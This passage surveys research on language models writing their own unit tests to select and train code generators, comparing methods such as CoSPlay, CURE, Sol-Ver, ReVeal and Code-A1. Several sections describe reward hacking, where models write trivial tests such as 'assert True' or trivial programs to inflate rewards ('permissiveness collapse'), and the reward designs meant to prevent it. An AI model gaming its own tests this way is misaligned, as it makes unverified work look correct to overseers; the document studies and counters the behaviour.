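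The method fails when most tests are based on the same misreading of the task. Suppose one test correctly expects 3 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8 and all the others expect what a count of values below n would give. The others then rank the wrong programs first, and the correct test's weight falls to zero because it disagrees with that ranking. The results on MBPP fit this explanation. On the 52 tasks where the tests did not favour correct programs on average, the best set of weights solved only 16. On the 14 hardest tasks, no method solved more than one.

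*ExeCRE* (2026) instead estimates each program's error rate from the full record of which programs agree. In one of its examples, a plain majority vote goes wrong because incorrect programs agree, but the estimated error rates favour three programs over the other four and lead to a correct choice. The method falls back on the public tests when no program reaches an estimated reliability of 0.95. A method like this can help when the wrong programs agree on some inputs and differ on others, but not when they share one mistake throughout.

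*B4* (Chen, 2024) uses probability more thoroughly, scoring each group of programs by how probable the whole matrix would be if that group were correct, given prior assumptions about how often programs and tests are right. In the hardest settings, this beat the best earlier rule by up to 50% (relative). The calculation is approximate, but Cai found that an exact version with the default prior assumptions made the same choice in all 4,035 comparisons on 1,345 matrices from CoSPlay. Once a rule is reasonably good, then, further gains are more likely to come from better programs and tests than from more exact calculation.

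### Improving the tests along with the programs

CoSPlay is designed to supply that better evidence without trusted tests or training. It works on one problem at a time, in four stages.

Before writing any code, the model drafts short hints about how to solve the problem and expands them, singly or in pairs, into fuller plans. It then lists ways a program following each plan could fail, which Hu and colleagues call attack ideas. For the "at most n" task, a plan might be to compare each value with n, and the matching attack idea would be an input list that contains n itself.

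The model then writes 16 programs from the plans, and inputs for 16 tests. Half of the inputs come from attack ideas and half are ordinary valid inputs. The model works out the answer for each input four times, and the test is kept only if at least three answers agree. This vote removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a misreading that the model repeats. If it wrongly answers 1 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8 all four times, the test still passes the vote.

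Next come up to five rounds of repair, each with four steps:

1. Programs that fail every test make way for new ones.
2. The model rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that no program passes. It sees the old test and the programs that passed it, because a test with so little support may share a mistake with those few programs.
3. The model repairs programs with the help of the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all of them pass. Every program that fails this test gets a repair.
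4. New tests replace those that every program passes or every program fails, because neither kind helps to rank the programs.

A computer reruns all the programs on all the tests after each step. The rounds end early if every program passes every test.

In the last stage, several programs may tie for the highest pass count. CoSPlay runs them on new random inputs, whose correct outputs don't need to be known, and groups the programs that produce the same outputs. It submits a program from the largest group, with an adjustment for programs that crash on some inputs.

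Hu and colleagues offer a proof that the largest group will be correct once there are enough inputs and programs. The proof assumes that no wrong program returns any single value too often across random inputs, but wrong programs can meet this condition and still share a mistake. For example, programs that all make the mistake of counting the values below n return many different numbers across different lists, but they all return the same number on any given list. If they are in the majority, they form the largest group. The data support this stage better than the proof does, since most wrong programs ended up in groups of one or two.

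The repair rounds carry a similar risk. Suppose four of five programs wrongly count only the values below n, while the fifth correctly includes values equal to n. There are three tests, all with n = 5. All five programs pass the test with the list 3, 8. Only the correct program passes the test that expects 3 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8, so step 2 marks this correct test as suspicious and rewrites it. The four wrong programs pass the test that expects 1 for the list 2, 5, so step 3 asks the model to change the correct program to pass it too. If the model complies, all five programs now have the same mistake. The rounds move the programs towards the behaviour most of them already share, which helps if that behaviour is correct.

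### What CoSPlay gained

Hu and colleagues tested CoSPlay on 1,345 problems from four benchmarks, mostly from programming contests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ordinary best-of-16, which submits the program that passes the most of 16 self-written tests, solved 22.1% of the problems. CoSPlay solved 33.2%, slightly more than CURE-7B, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with trusted tests. The share of self-written tests with a correct expected output rose from 14.6% to 78.3%.

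Changing only the selection rule helped little. Applying CodeT to the original programs and tests solved 22.9% of problems, and grouping by output solved 24.4%. Using CoSPlay's final tests to choose among ordinary programs from the same model raised the share to 31.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better tests for choosing programs rather than from repairing the programs.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, on samples of 200 problems and before the final grouping by output.

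| Version, with Qwen2.5-7B | Self-written tests that are correct | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-16 | 12.5% | 26.5% |
| CoSPlay without plans and attack ideas | 32.5% | 30.3% |
| Without the repair rounds | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Without the vote on expected outputs | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Keeping tests that every program fails | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Keeping tests that every program passes | 83.9% | 34.3% |
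| Complete CoSPlay | 78.7% | 36.7% |

A higher share of correct tests doesn't always lead to a better choice of program. Keeping the tests that every program passes raises that share but worsens the choice, because many of those tests are too easy to catch mistakes. On Codeforces problems, 85.0% of CoSPlay's final tests were correct, yet it solved only 16.8% of the problems. Part of the rise in accuracy also comes from discarding tests that no program passes. Many of those tests are wrong, but some may correctly test edge cases that every program gets wrong.

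CoSPlay used about 682,000 tokens per problem, 28 times as many as best-of-16, so comparing the two isn't fair in terms of compute. Best-of-256 used slightly more tokens than CoSPlay. With Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-256 solved 22.5% of the sampled problems, fewer than best-of-16 and about the same as a single program drawn at random (22.7%). CoSPlay, with its final grouping by output, solved 37.2%. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, going from 16 programs and tests to 256 raised the share solved from 36.8% to 40.3%, and CoSPlay reached 45.0%.

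The threshold probably explains this difference. About 15% of the 7B model's raw tests were correct, compared with 32% of the 14B model's. If a is 0.6, 15% is enough only when b is below about 0.07. The 7B model probably fell below its threshold on many problems, and the 14B model on fewer. Extra tests could not help on those problems. This evidence is indirect, because a and b vary from problem to problem and nobody measured them here.

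Plain sampling beat CoSPlay once, on LiveBench, the easiest of the four benchmarks, where best-of-256 with the 14B model solved 60.0% of problems and CoSPlay solved 59.0%. Each figure comes from three samples of 50 problems, so the gap is only one or two problems. Still, the result suggests that elaborate repair isn't worth the effort when the model already writes good programs and tests.

Stronger models gained less from CoSPlay. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 65.7% of the sampled problems with best-of-16 and 68.2% with CoSPlay, while Gemini-2.0-Flash solved 53.8% and 55.3%. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Results also varied by benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 39.3% to 50.0% on Codeforces problems but fell from 77.3% to 76.0% on LiveBench and from 82.7% to 80.0% on LiveCodeBench.

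Hu and colleagues attribute this unevenness to how strong the model is relative to the problem. If the model is too weak, too few of its first tests are correct, so pass counts no longer indicate which code is correct, and the repairs spread mistakes. They cite a 7B model trained by a method called Absolute Zero, which did worse on Codeforces problems with CoSPlay than without it. If the model is already very good, the tests and programs that CoSPlay replaces are about as good as their replacements, so each round mostly adds noise. CoSPlay works best between these extremes. This explanation fits the results well, but a user cannot tell in advance which case a new problem falls into, because finding out would require trusted answers.

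Cai's outside analysis of the final programs from one run with the 7B model found that in 774 of the 1,345 pools, no program passed even the limited set of hidden tests that came with the data. Any selection rule could therefore have solved at most 42% of the problems from these pools, and CoSPlay's 33.2% is more than three quarters of that maximum. For a model of this size, writing a correct program was a larger obstacle than selecting one.

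Cai also found 156 pools in which two or more apparently correct programs passed different self-written tests. This contradicts the threshold's assumption that a correct program passes exactly the correct tests, although some of these programs may have looked correct only because the hidden tests were incomplete. The threshold is a good guide to what makes tests useful, but its exact value may not be accurate for a particular problem.

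### Stronger models that take notes between attempts

In *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied self-written tests to much stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Their method also works on one problem at a time without changing the model. In each of eight rounds, the model writes two programs using different strategies, such as dynamic programming and a greedy method. It chooses the best program so far, compares the others with it and adds what went wrong to a short list of things to avoid. This list shapes the strategies for the next round.

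The model writes tests for typical inputs, edge cases and boundary conditions, and favours programs that pass more of them. It is instructed to write tests that distinguish between the programs, so it looks for inputs likely to produce different outputs. This is a sensible use of a small number of tests, because an input for which all the programs give the same output can't change their ranking.

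The researchers tried the method with and without the tests on 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems. In the table, "best possible choice" is the share of problems for which at least one round produced a correct program.

| Model | Version | Problems solved | Best possible choice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | One attempt | 63.5% | | |
| o4-mini | Strategies and notes | 66.5% | 78.3% | 11.8 |
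| o4-mini | Strategies, notes and self-written tests | 73.9% | 78.8% | 4.9 |
| o3 | One attempt | 57.1% | | |
| o3 | Strategies and notes | 61.6% | 77.8% | 16.3 |
| o3 | Strategies, notes and self-written tests | 71.9% | 75.4% | 3.5 |

Running the tests added 7.4 points for o4-mini and 10.3 for o3. The score the models would get by always choosing their best program hardly changed for o4-mini and fell slightly for o3, so the tests helped the models choose among their programs rather than write better ones. This comparison is the best evidence in favour of self-written tests for capable models, because it removes only the tests.

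The models may not have done this entirely on their own judgement. They were told to include the worked examples from the task description among their tests. Those examples come from the people who set the problem, so the models had a few trusted tests, and Zhuang and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had removed such examples, so their result is a purer test of agreement, though with far weaker models.

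After eight rounds, o4-mini had solved 28% of the 203 problems after failing them at first, but it now failed another 15% that it had originally solved. Chance probably explains part of this loss, because a model that solves a problem on one attempt may well fail it on the next.

One AtCoder problem in the study shows how self-written tests can fail and how a model may still recover. The task is to turn one row of 0s and 1s into another by flipping digits one at a time, with the smallest total penalty. For four rounds the model's programs passed most of its own tests and failed the hidden ones. They did not allow for flipping a digit that was already right and flipping it back later, which can reduce the penalty for other flips. By the fourth round the notes included this possibility, and in the fifth the model switched to a method that allowed for it and solved the problem. Independent sampling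 had produced no correct program in ten attempts.

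## The case for training one model to write both code and tests

CoSPlay and similar selection methods leave the model unchanged, so they start afresh on every problem. Training could make the improvement last. Some researchers argue that one model should learn to write code and tests together, since each skill helps the other. Better tests catch more wrong programs, which leaves better ones to learn from, while better programs make it easier to spot tests with wrong expected outputs.

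Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, give a reason to expect quick progress. Training data contains plenty of code but few good tests, so models start out much weaker at testing than at programming. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, solved 38.6% of the MBPP exercises, but only 18.6% of its test sets were free of errors. That share rose to 31.4% when the model reasoned before giving each expected output and took a majority vote over several attempts.

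### Training on programs and tests that agree

Sol-Ver (February 2025) uses no trusted tests in training. The model wrote about 103,000 programming problems, taking ideas from snippets of open-source code and some of the format from benchmark training sets. It then wrote programs and tests for these problems, and the researchers ran the programs on the tests. If at least one program passed every test for a problem, they treated that program and those tests as correct.

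The model first learns to imitate the agreed programs and tests. It then learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen answer and a rejected one to the same request. For code, the chosen program passed all the tests and the rejected one did not. For tests, the chosen answer is the agreed expected output, and the rejected one is a different output that the model gave for the same input. Training minimises

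$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π₀ is the probability the model gave an answer before this stage, and π is the probability it gives now. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the updates. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For the "at most n" task, the chosen program should contain `x <= n` and the rejected one `x < n`, but the pair is reversed if the tests also treat "at most n" as "less than n".

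The updated model then wrote new programs and tests for another round.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: problems solved | 38.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| MBPP: expected outputs correct | 42.7% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| MBPP: wrong programs accepted by the model's tests | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench: problems solved | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
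| LiveCodeBench: expected outputs correct | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| LiveCodeBench: wrong programs accepted by the model's tests | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |

Lin and colleagues report average relative gains of 19.63% for code and 17.49% for tests. The code average counts the LiveCodeBench gain as 33%, which is the improvement divided by the final score. Dividing by the starting score gives 49%. The figure for tests is the average relative drop in wrong programs that the tests accept. On LiveCodeBench, the accuracy of the tests' expected outputs improved more than that, roughly doubling.

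Most of the gain in code came in the first round, which added 7.7 of the 9.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.2 of the 2.4 on MBPP. The third round added 0.2 points on MBPP, or one problem in 500. It also used a stricter filter, which required programs to pass tests from the models of both earlier rounds, so even this gain may not come from repetition alone.

The tests did improve with each round. One problem is to convert seconds to whole minutes. For 3,781 seconds, the expected output in the model's test was 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the correct answer, after the third.

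Requiring programs to pass all their tests mattered a good deal. In the first round, only 45% of the problems had a program that did. The researchers tried to use more of the data by accepting programs that passed only some tests, which doubled the number of preference pairs from about 12,500 to 25,500. The resulting model solved 36.0% of MBPP, less than before any training.

When the untrained model used its own tests to choose among its programs, its MBPP score fell from 38.6% to 35.0%, yet training on agreement between the same kinds of programs and tests helped. The filter may also explain this difference, because training can leave out problems with bad tests, while selection has to produce an answer for every problem.

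### Rewarding tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

Sol-Ver treats agreement as correctness, whereas CURE uses trusted tests to decide which programs are correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced CURE in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025). It needs no reference solutions, but both of its rewards depend on the trusted tests that come with its training set of about 4,500 contest problems.

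For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and a program that passes all of them counts as correct. The reward for tests comes from the threshold calculation for pass counts. With r, a and b as before (the share of correct tests, and a wrong program's chances of passing a correct test and a wrong one), a correct program's average lead per test is

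$$\mu = r(1-a) - (1-r)b$$

This is positive exactly when r is above the threshold. Doubling μ cuts the number of tests needed for the same guarantee to a quarter, by a bound much like the one in *ACES*. CURE therefore trains the model to write tests that increase μ.

If every correct program passes a test, CURE's reward for that test is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. Suppose the model has written three correct programs for the "at most n" task and two wrong ones that count only values below n. For this example, the table compares CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives 1 whenever all the correct programs pass.

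| List, with n = 5 | Expected output | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | CURE reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 5 | 1 (should be 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2, 5 | 7 (should be 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler reward gives the same score to a test on the easy list 3, 8 as to one on the edge case, so it doesn't train the model to look for edge cases. Wang and colleagues trained a 14B model for 100 steps with each reward. With the simpler one, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. By the threshold formula, the share of tests that must be correct falls from about 20% with the simpler reward to 13% with CURE's.

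They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B for 350 steps each. Averaged over the two models and five benchmarks, joint training raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 points, single-attempt code accuracy by 5.3 points and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0. Training on code alone did not make the tests more accurate, so it improved selection with self-written tests less.

In a later stage, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-14B without trusted tests, using tests from a 4B model that had already been through CURE. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. However, the 4B model was a reasoning model that solved 74.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, against 33.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. This shows that tests from a stronger model can replace trusted tests when training a weaker one, but the weaker model was not improving on its own judgement.

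### Making the check part of the answer

In ReVeal, by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), the model alternates between writing and checking code within a single long answer. It writes a program, lists ways it might fail, writes tests for them and runs the program. It then reads the results, revises the program and its tests, and repeats until the program passes or it reaches the turn limit, which is three during training.

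During training, the method relies heavily on the trusted tests and verified solutions that come with its 11,151 contest problems. Before a self-written test runs on the model's program, the system checks the test against a verified solution and withholds the result if the test is wrong. After training, the model has no such check and must rely on whatever tests it writes.

The final program earns up to 5 points according to the share of trusted tests it passes, plus or minus 1 point for the format of the answer. Each turn also earns its own reward, which is the increase in points over the previous version for a revised program and the share of correct tests for a set of tests. If a revision raises the share of trusted tests passed from 60% to 90%, its turn reward is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

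A model could exploit such a scheme by writing a trivial program that is easy to check. To prevent this, ReVeal does not reward a writing turn for the tests that follow it. It does reward a checking turn for the improvement in the next program. In the example, if four of the five tests were correct, the checking turn receives 0.8 for its tests and 1.5 for the improvement, or 2.3 in total. The test reward is the same for easy and hard cases, and the larger reward for improvement partly makes up for this.

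During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The stronger of the two 32B models that Jin and colleagues trained reached 36.9% accuracy on LiveCodeBench after one turn, 39.5% after three and 42.4% after 19. Reinforcement learning without any self-written tests brought the same model to 36.5%, so learning to test hardly improved the first program, and the benefit came from checking and revising. In the one comparison the researchers ran, the separate rewards for each turn raised accuracy only slightly, from 37.5% to 38.0%.

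### Taking the answers from an interpreter

CURE and ReVeal both need people to supply problems and trusted answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model invent its own tasks and took the answers from Python. The model writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Three kinds of task follow from the result:

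- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short message describing the program, write a program that also works on examples the model has not seen.

The same model invents the tasks and solves them. It gets no reward for inventing a task that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward for inventing a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so two successes in eight attempts give 0.75. This favours tasks that are hard but still possible. The reward for a correct solution is 1. The process began with a single seed program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers think even this was unnecessary.

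This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%, slightly above the 61.3% of the best comparable model trained on curated coding problems. The score rose by 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench but by only 0.3 on a stricter version of MBPP. In coding, the 3B, 7B and 14B models gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, so Zhao and colleagues' observation that larger models gained more holds only for mathematics.

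The interpreter shows only what an invented program does. Nothing checks the message that describes the program, so a program containing `x < n` could come with a message that says "at most n". The model also doesn't practise writing tests from a task description. It does practise the closely related task of predicting outputs, but there it can see the program that produces them.

### The incentive to write trivial tests

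A model that writes both code and tests can raise its rewards by making the tests easier. Suppose a program earns a reward for passing tests, and a test earns one when programs pass it. A test that gives the program an empty list and expects a count of 0 then helps earn both rewards, since almost any program will pass. Further training makes such tests more common, and the rewards rise even if the code does not improve. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls this permissiveness collapse.

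CURE avoids rewarding such tests because it uses trusted data to identify wrong programs. Nunez also uses trusted data, but rewards a test according to how much its passes and failures reveal about which programs are correct. A test that every program passes therefore gets no reward. A test that only wrong programs pass is just as informative as one that only correct programs pass, so a second condition withholds the reward unless passing is positively correlated with correctness. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose by 5.8 points for a 7B model and 7.1 for a 14B model.

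The problem is harder without trusted data. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a selection rule such as CodeT to pick a group of programs that are probably correct. Programs in the group earn a reward, and so does a test that one of them passes. The Python statement `assert True` would always earn that reward, so *ZeroCoder* makes small changes to the chosen program and rewards a test for each changed version that fails it. If the program contains `x <= n`, one version might contain `x < n`, and only a test in which `x` equals `n` would catch the difference.

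This works well when the chosen program is correct. But if the chosen program mistakenly contains `x < n`, one of the changed versions may be the correct program, and a test then earns a reward for rejecting correct code. Even so, the method improved the code of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by up to 14.5% and its tests by 15.6%, both relative to the untrained model. With ten labelled examples to adjust the selection rule during training, the gains were 21.6% and 24.3%.

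### Two models with opposed rewards

In *Code-A1* (March 2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that using one model to write both code and tests has a drawback whether or not the model sees the program while writing tests. If it does, it can target the program's weak points, but it can also write tests that the program is sure to pass. If it sees only the task description, its tests are general and miss mistakes specific to the program. They instead train two models, one to write code and the other to write tests that expose mistakes in that code.

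Suppose that a program passes a share p of the new tests and that a share v of the tests is valid. In its simplest form, the scheme pays the coding model p and the testing model ½v + ½(1 − p). If one model collected both rewards, its total would be

$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}p$$

The combined reward for coding and testing is highest, at 1.5, when the tests are valid and every program passes. A separate testing model earns only 0.5 then, and up to 1 if the program fails. The combined figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a test usually receives only the testing reward during training. The study doesn't measure how often a single model would cheat in this way, since its single-model version never saw the programs it was testing.

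The two models start as identical copies. Training uses 9,688 tasks with verified solutions, which are used to check each test and correct any wrong expected output. A "Mistake Book" stores the tests that earlier programs failed. New programs must pass these tests too, which keeps the coding model from forgetting repairs it has learned. Once a task has stored tests, the testing model gets a higher reward if programs do worse on its new tests than on the stored ones.

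The next table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. "Trusted tests" means ordinary reinforcement learning with the tests that came with the tasks.

| Model size | Before training | Trusted tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

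Code-A1 scores higher at every size, but never by more than 1.5 points, and by only about a third of a point at 7B. The study doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The single model did nearly as well as training with trusted tests. It was also almost as good at testing, scoring 19.52 against 19.74 at 7B on the study's combined measure of test accuracy and bug-finding.

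The advantage seems to come from seeing the code. When the researchers hid the programs from the 1.5B testing model, the average coding score fell from 56.95% to 55.00%, below the single model's 55.88%, so separating the roles did not help by itself. In one case, the trained testing model, with access to the code, caught a mistake that the trusted tests had missed. The program had to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, but it could return the same set twice. The testing model wrote lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose the mistake.

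Training separate models to write code and tests doesn't remove the need for a carefully designed reward either. When the testing model was rewarded only for writing valid tests, it learned to write trivial ones, even though it received none of the coding model's reward.

### How much trusted data remains

The systems differ most in how much they take from outside the model.

| System | Who writes the tasks | Who supplies the expected outputs | What training rewards | Trusted data that remains |
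|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | The model, inspired by code snippets | The model, by majority vote | Programs and tests that agree | No trusted tests or solutions |
| CURE | Contest organisers | The model, for its own tests | Programs that pass trusted tests; tests that separate correct programs from wrong ones | Trusted tests for about 4,500 tasks |
| ReVeal | Contest organisers | The model, with verified solutions as a check in training | Programs that pass trusted tests; tests that are correct and lead to better programs | Trusted tests and verified solutions for 11,151 tasks |
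| Absolute Zero | The model | Python, by running the model's programs | Tasks of suitable difficulty; correct solutions | The interpreter and one seed program |
| ZeroCoder | An existing collection | The model | Programs in the chosen group; tests that agree with it and catch small changes | None, or ten labelled examples |
| Code-A1 | An existing collection | The testing model, with corrections from verified solutions | Programs that pass tests; valid tests that programs fail | Verified solutions for 9,688 tasks |

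Each study uses its own models and benchmarks, so the headline figures don't show which method is best. For example, *Code-A1* reports that its 7B model scored 70.72%, compared with 68.05% for CURE's 14B model. But the 7B model was specialised in code and scored 68.35% even before Code-A1's training.

Hu and colleagues compared CURE and Absolute Zero more evenly, running both on the same four benchmarks when they evaluated CoSPlay. In the last column below, each model's tests are used to choose among programs written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isolates the quality of the tests.

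| Model | Own tests that are correct | Solved by one program | Solved with best-of-16 | Solved when its tests choose among the same programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.6% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| The same after CURE | 54.9% | 22.5% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 13.3% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 27.0% | 10.2% | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.4% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 29.1% |
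| The same after CURE | 82.4% | 30.1% | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 19.5% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 26.3% |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 26.2% | 25.1% | 30.3% | 24.3% |

CURE scores about 11 points higher than Absolute Zero in best-of-16 at both model sizes, but its starting models were already about 10 to 13 points ahead. Training added similar amounts, 10.8 and 8.6 points for CURE and 9.9 and 10.2 for Absolute Zero. Absolute Zero's starting models had not learned to follow instructions, so some of its gain may come from learning to answer in the required form.

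The last column is clearer evidence for training on tests directly, because it shows that a model can get better at writing code without getting better at writing tests. CURE improved the choice of programs at both sizes. At 14B, Absolute Zero's tests were slightly worse for choosing programs than the untrained model's, although its code had improved a great deal.

### How long the gains might continue

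All these experiments used models far behind the best of late 2026, and the training runs were short. Sol-Ver stopped after three rounds, Code-A1 after 111 steps and CURE's larger models after 350. Within those limits, the case for joint training is good. Self-written tests improved a great deal, code improved less, and the two improvements together made selection more accurate. The evidence is strongest where the rewards were based partly on trusted tests or verified solutions. Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder show that gains are possible without them, at least for a while.

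We don't yet know whether much longer training would add to these gains or undo them, but there are some early warning signs. Fan and colleagues found that a fixed selection rule became less reliable as the model changed, so they added the ten labelled examples. The 14B model from CURE wrote accurate tests but repeated many of the same inputs. When Hu and colleagues applied CoSPlay, which draws on a wider range of ideas for tests, to this model, best-of-16 accuracy rose from 41.8% to 46.2% even though the share of correct tests fell slightly. They suspect that reinforcement learning had made the tests more correct but less varied. If so, longer training could keep making the tests more accurate while they cover fewer and fewer of the ways a program can fail.

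## The case for a check from outside the model, such as a verified solution

The joint-training systems with the clearest gains took part of their reward from trusted tests or verified solutions. Some researchers would expect this, because when a program and its tests come from the same reading of a task, their agreement shows only that they are consistent, not that the reading is right. Checking the reading requires something that doesn't depend on it, such as a verified solution.

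### Consistency is not correctness

Sion and April make this argument about coding agents. A mistake about the task is enough to cause the problem, even if the model doesn't game its tests.

A small calculation shows why more self-written tests don't help. Suppose a model misreads 20% of its tasks and bases both the program and the tests on whatever reading it formed. The program passes the tests 90% of the time whether the reading is right or wrong, since the failures come only from slips in the code. After a pass, the probability that the model misread the task is

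$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 0.2$$

This is what it was before the test. Now suppose the tests come from someone who read the task correctly, and a program based on the misreading passes them only 30% of the time. After a pass, the probability of a misreading falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.08$$

Self-written tests still catch slips, and they can catch a misreading that the model doesn't repeat on every attempt.

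Sion and April distinguish a shared misreading from a second problem, in which the model reads the task correctly but tests only part of it. Suppose the program correctly counts the values that are at most n, but the only test uses the list 3, 8 with n = 5. If a later edit changes `x <= n` to `x < n`, the test still passes. Better test inputs are enough to solve this problem, but they can't correct a shared misreading, because the expected outputs would still be wrong.

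In their own experiment, the only flaw the researchers found in the tests was that they were incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services from written specifications, along with its own tests. A fresh copy of the same model, which had not seen that work, wrote tests from the specifications alone and added more after reading the code. The researchers prepared 46 versions of the services, each with one small mistake. On average, the original tests caught 85.1% of the mistakes and the fresh copy's tests caught 95.4%.

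All the services that the model delivered were correct, so the study couldn't show what happens when code and tests are based on the same misreading of the specification. The original tests missed planted faults in behaviour that the model had programmed correctly but never tested. In one specification, the key that prevents a retried payment from being charged twice belongs to the user, but a planted fault tied it to the login session. The original tests missed this fault and a similar one in all five runs, while the fresh copy's tests caught them in six of the ten cases.

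Tests from GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85.1%, no more than the original tests. With only one such model, we can't tell whether the result reflects its testing ability or the value of using a different provider.

Tests written by a fresh copy of the model still depend on a model's reading of the task. Only 0.7% of the fresh copy's tests were wrong, but they would have blocked a correct service in 8 of the 15 runs. When a program fails a test, someone has to decide which of the two is wrong, and a verified solution can often settle the question.

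### How a verified solution helps to find edge cases

A verified solution can help in two ways. Reading it may suggest inputs to try, as Zhang and colleagues found when they showed models correct human programs, and running it gives the expected outputs. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The model receives the task description and the verified solution.
2. It writes an input generator, which is a program that produces test inputs.
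3. A validator, another small program, discards inputs that break the rules of the task.
4. The computer runs the verified solution on the remaining inputs and records its answers as the expected outputs.
5. The candidates run on the same inputs, and the procedure keeps those on which at least one candidate gives a different answer from the verified solution.

*CodeContests+* (2025) explains that contest organisers use generators because some inputs are too large or complex to write by hand. Generators are also useful for models, which often make mistakes when they write input values directly, as *rStar-Coder* (2025) notes.

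Suppose the "at most n" task allows lists of 1 to 100 whole numbers, with every number and n itself between 1 and 100. The comparison `x <= n` in the verified solution suggests a generator that always puts n in the list:

```python
import random

def make_input():
    n = random.randint(1, 100)
    xs = [random.randint(1, 100) for _ in range(4)]
    xs[random.randrange(4)] = n    # the list now contains n
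    return xs, n

def is_valid(xs, n):
    return 1 <= len(xs) <= 100 and all(1 <= v <= 100 for v in xs + [n])
```

Purely random lists would rarely contain it. The next table adds inputs from other generators and compares two wrong candidates with the verified solution, all with n = 5.

| List | Verified solution | Candidate that counts values below n | Candidate that counts repeated values once | Result |
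|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dropped, since all agree |
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Kept |
| 2, 2, 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Kept |
| empty | | | | Discarded as invalid |

The comparison in step 5 has to include the verified solution. If every candidate counts the values below n, they all return 1 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8. A rule that keeps only inputs on which the candidates differ would drop this input. The verified solution returns 3, so the procedure keeps the input and rejects all the candidates.

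### How much the inputs matter

Correct expected outputs are of little use if the test inputs are too easy. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, had GPT-4o write test inputs for contest problems and took the expected outputs from human solutions. The model was given one of these solutions when it wrote the inputs.

It wrote ten small inputs directly and wrote generators for random ones. If a task had only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, it wrote a generator for each answer so that the tests would cover them all. It also described several plausible but flawed programs, worked out when each would fail or run too slowly, and wrote a generator for each of those situations.

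He and colleagues then used the tests to judge programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for 1,253 problems. The table gives precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that the tests accept), averaged over four difficulty levels. TACO is an existing collection of problems and tests.

| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
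| Inputs that the model wrote directly | 42.4% | 92.3% |
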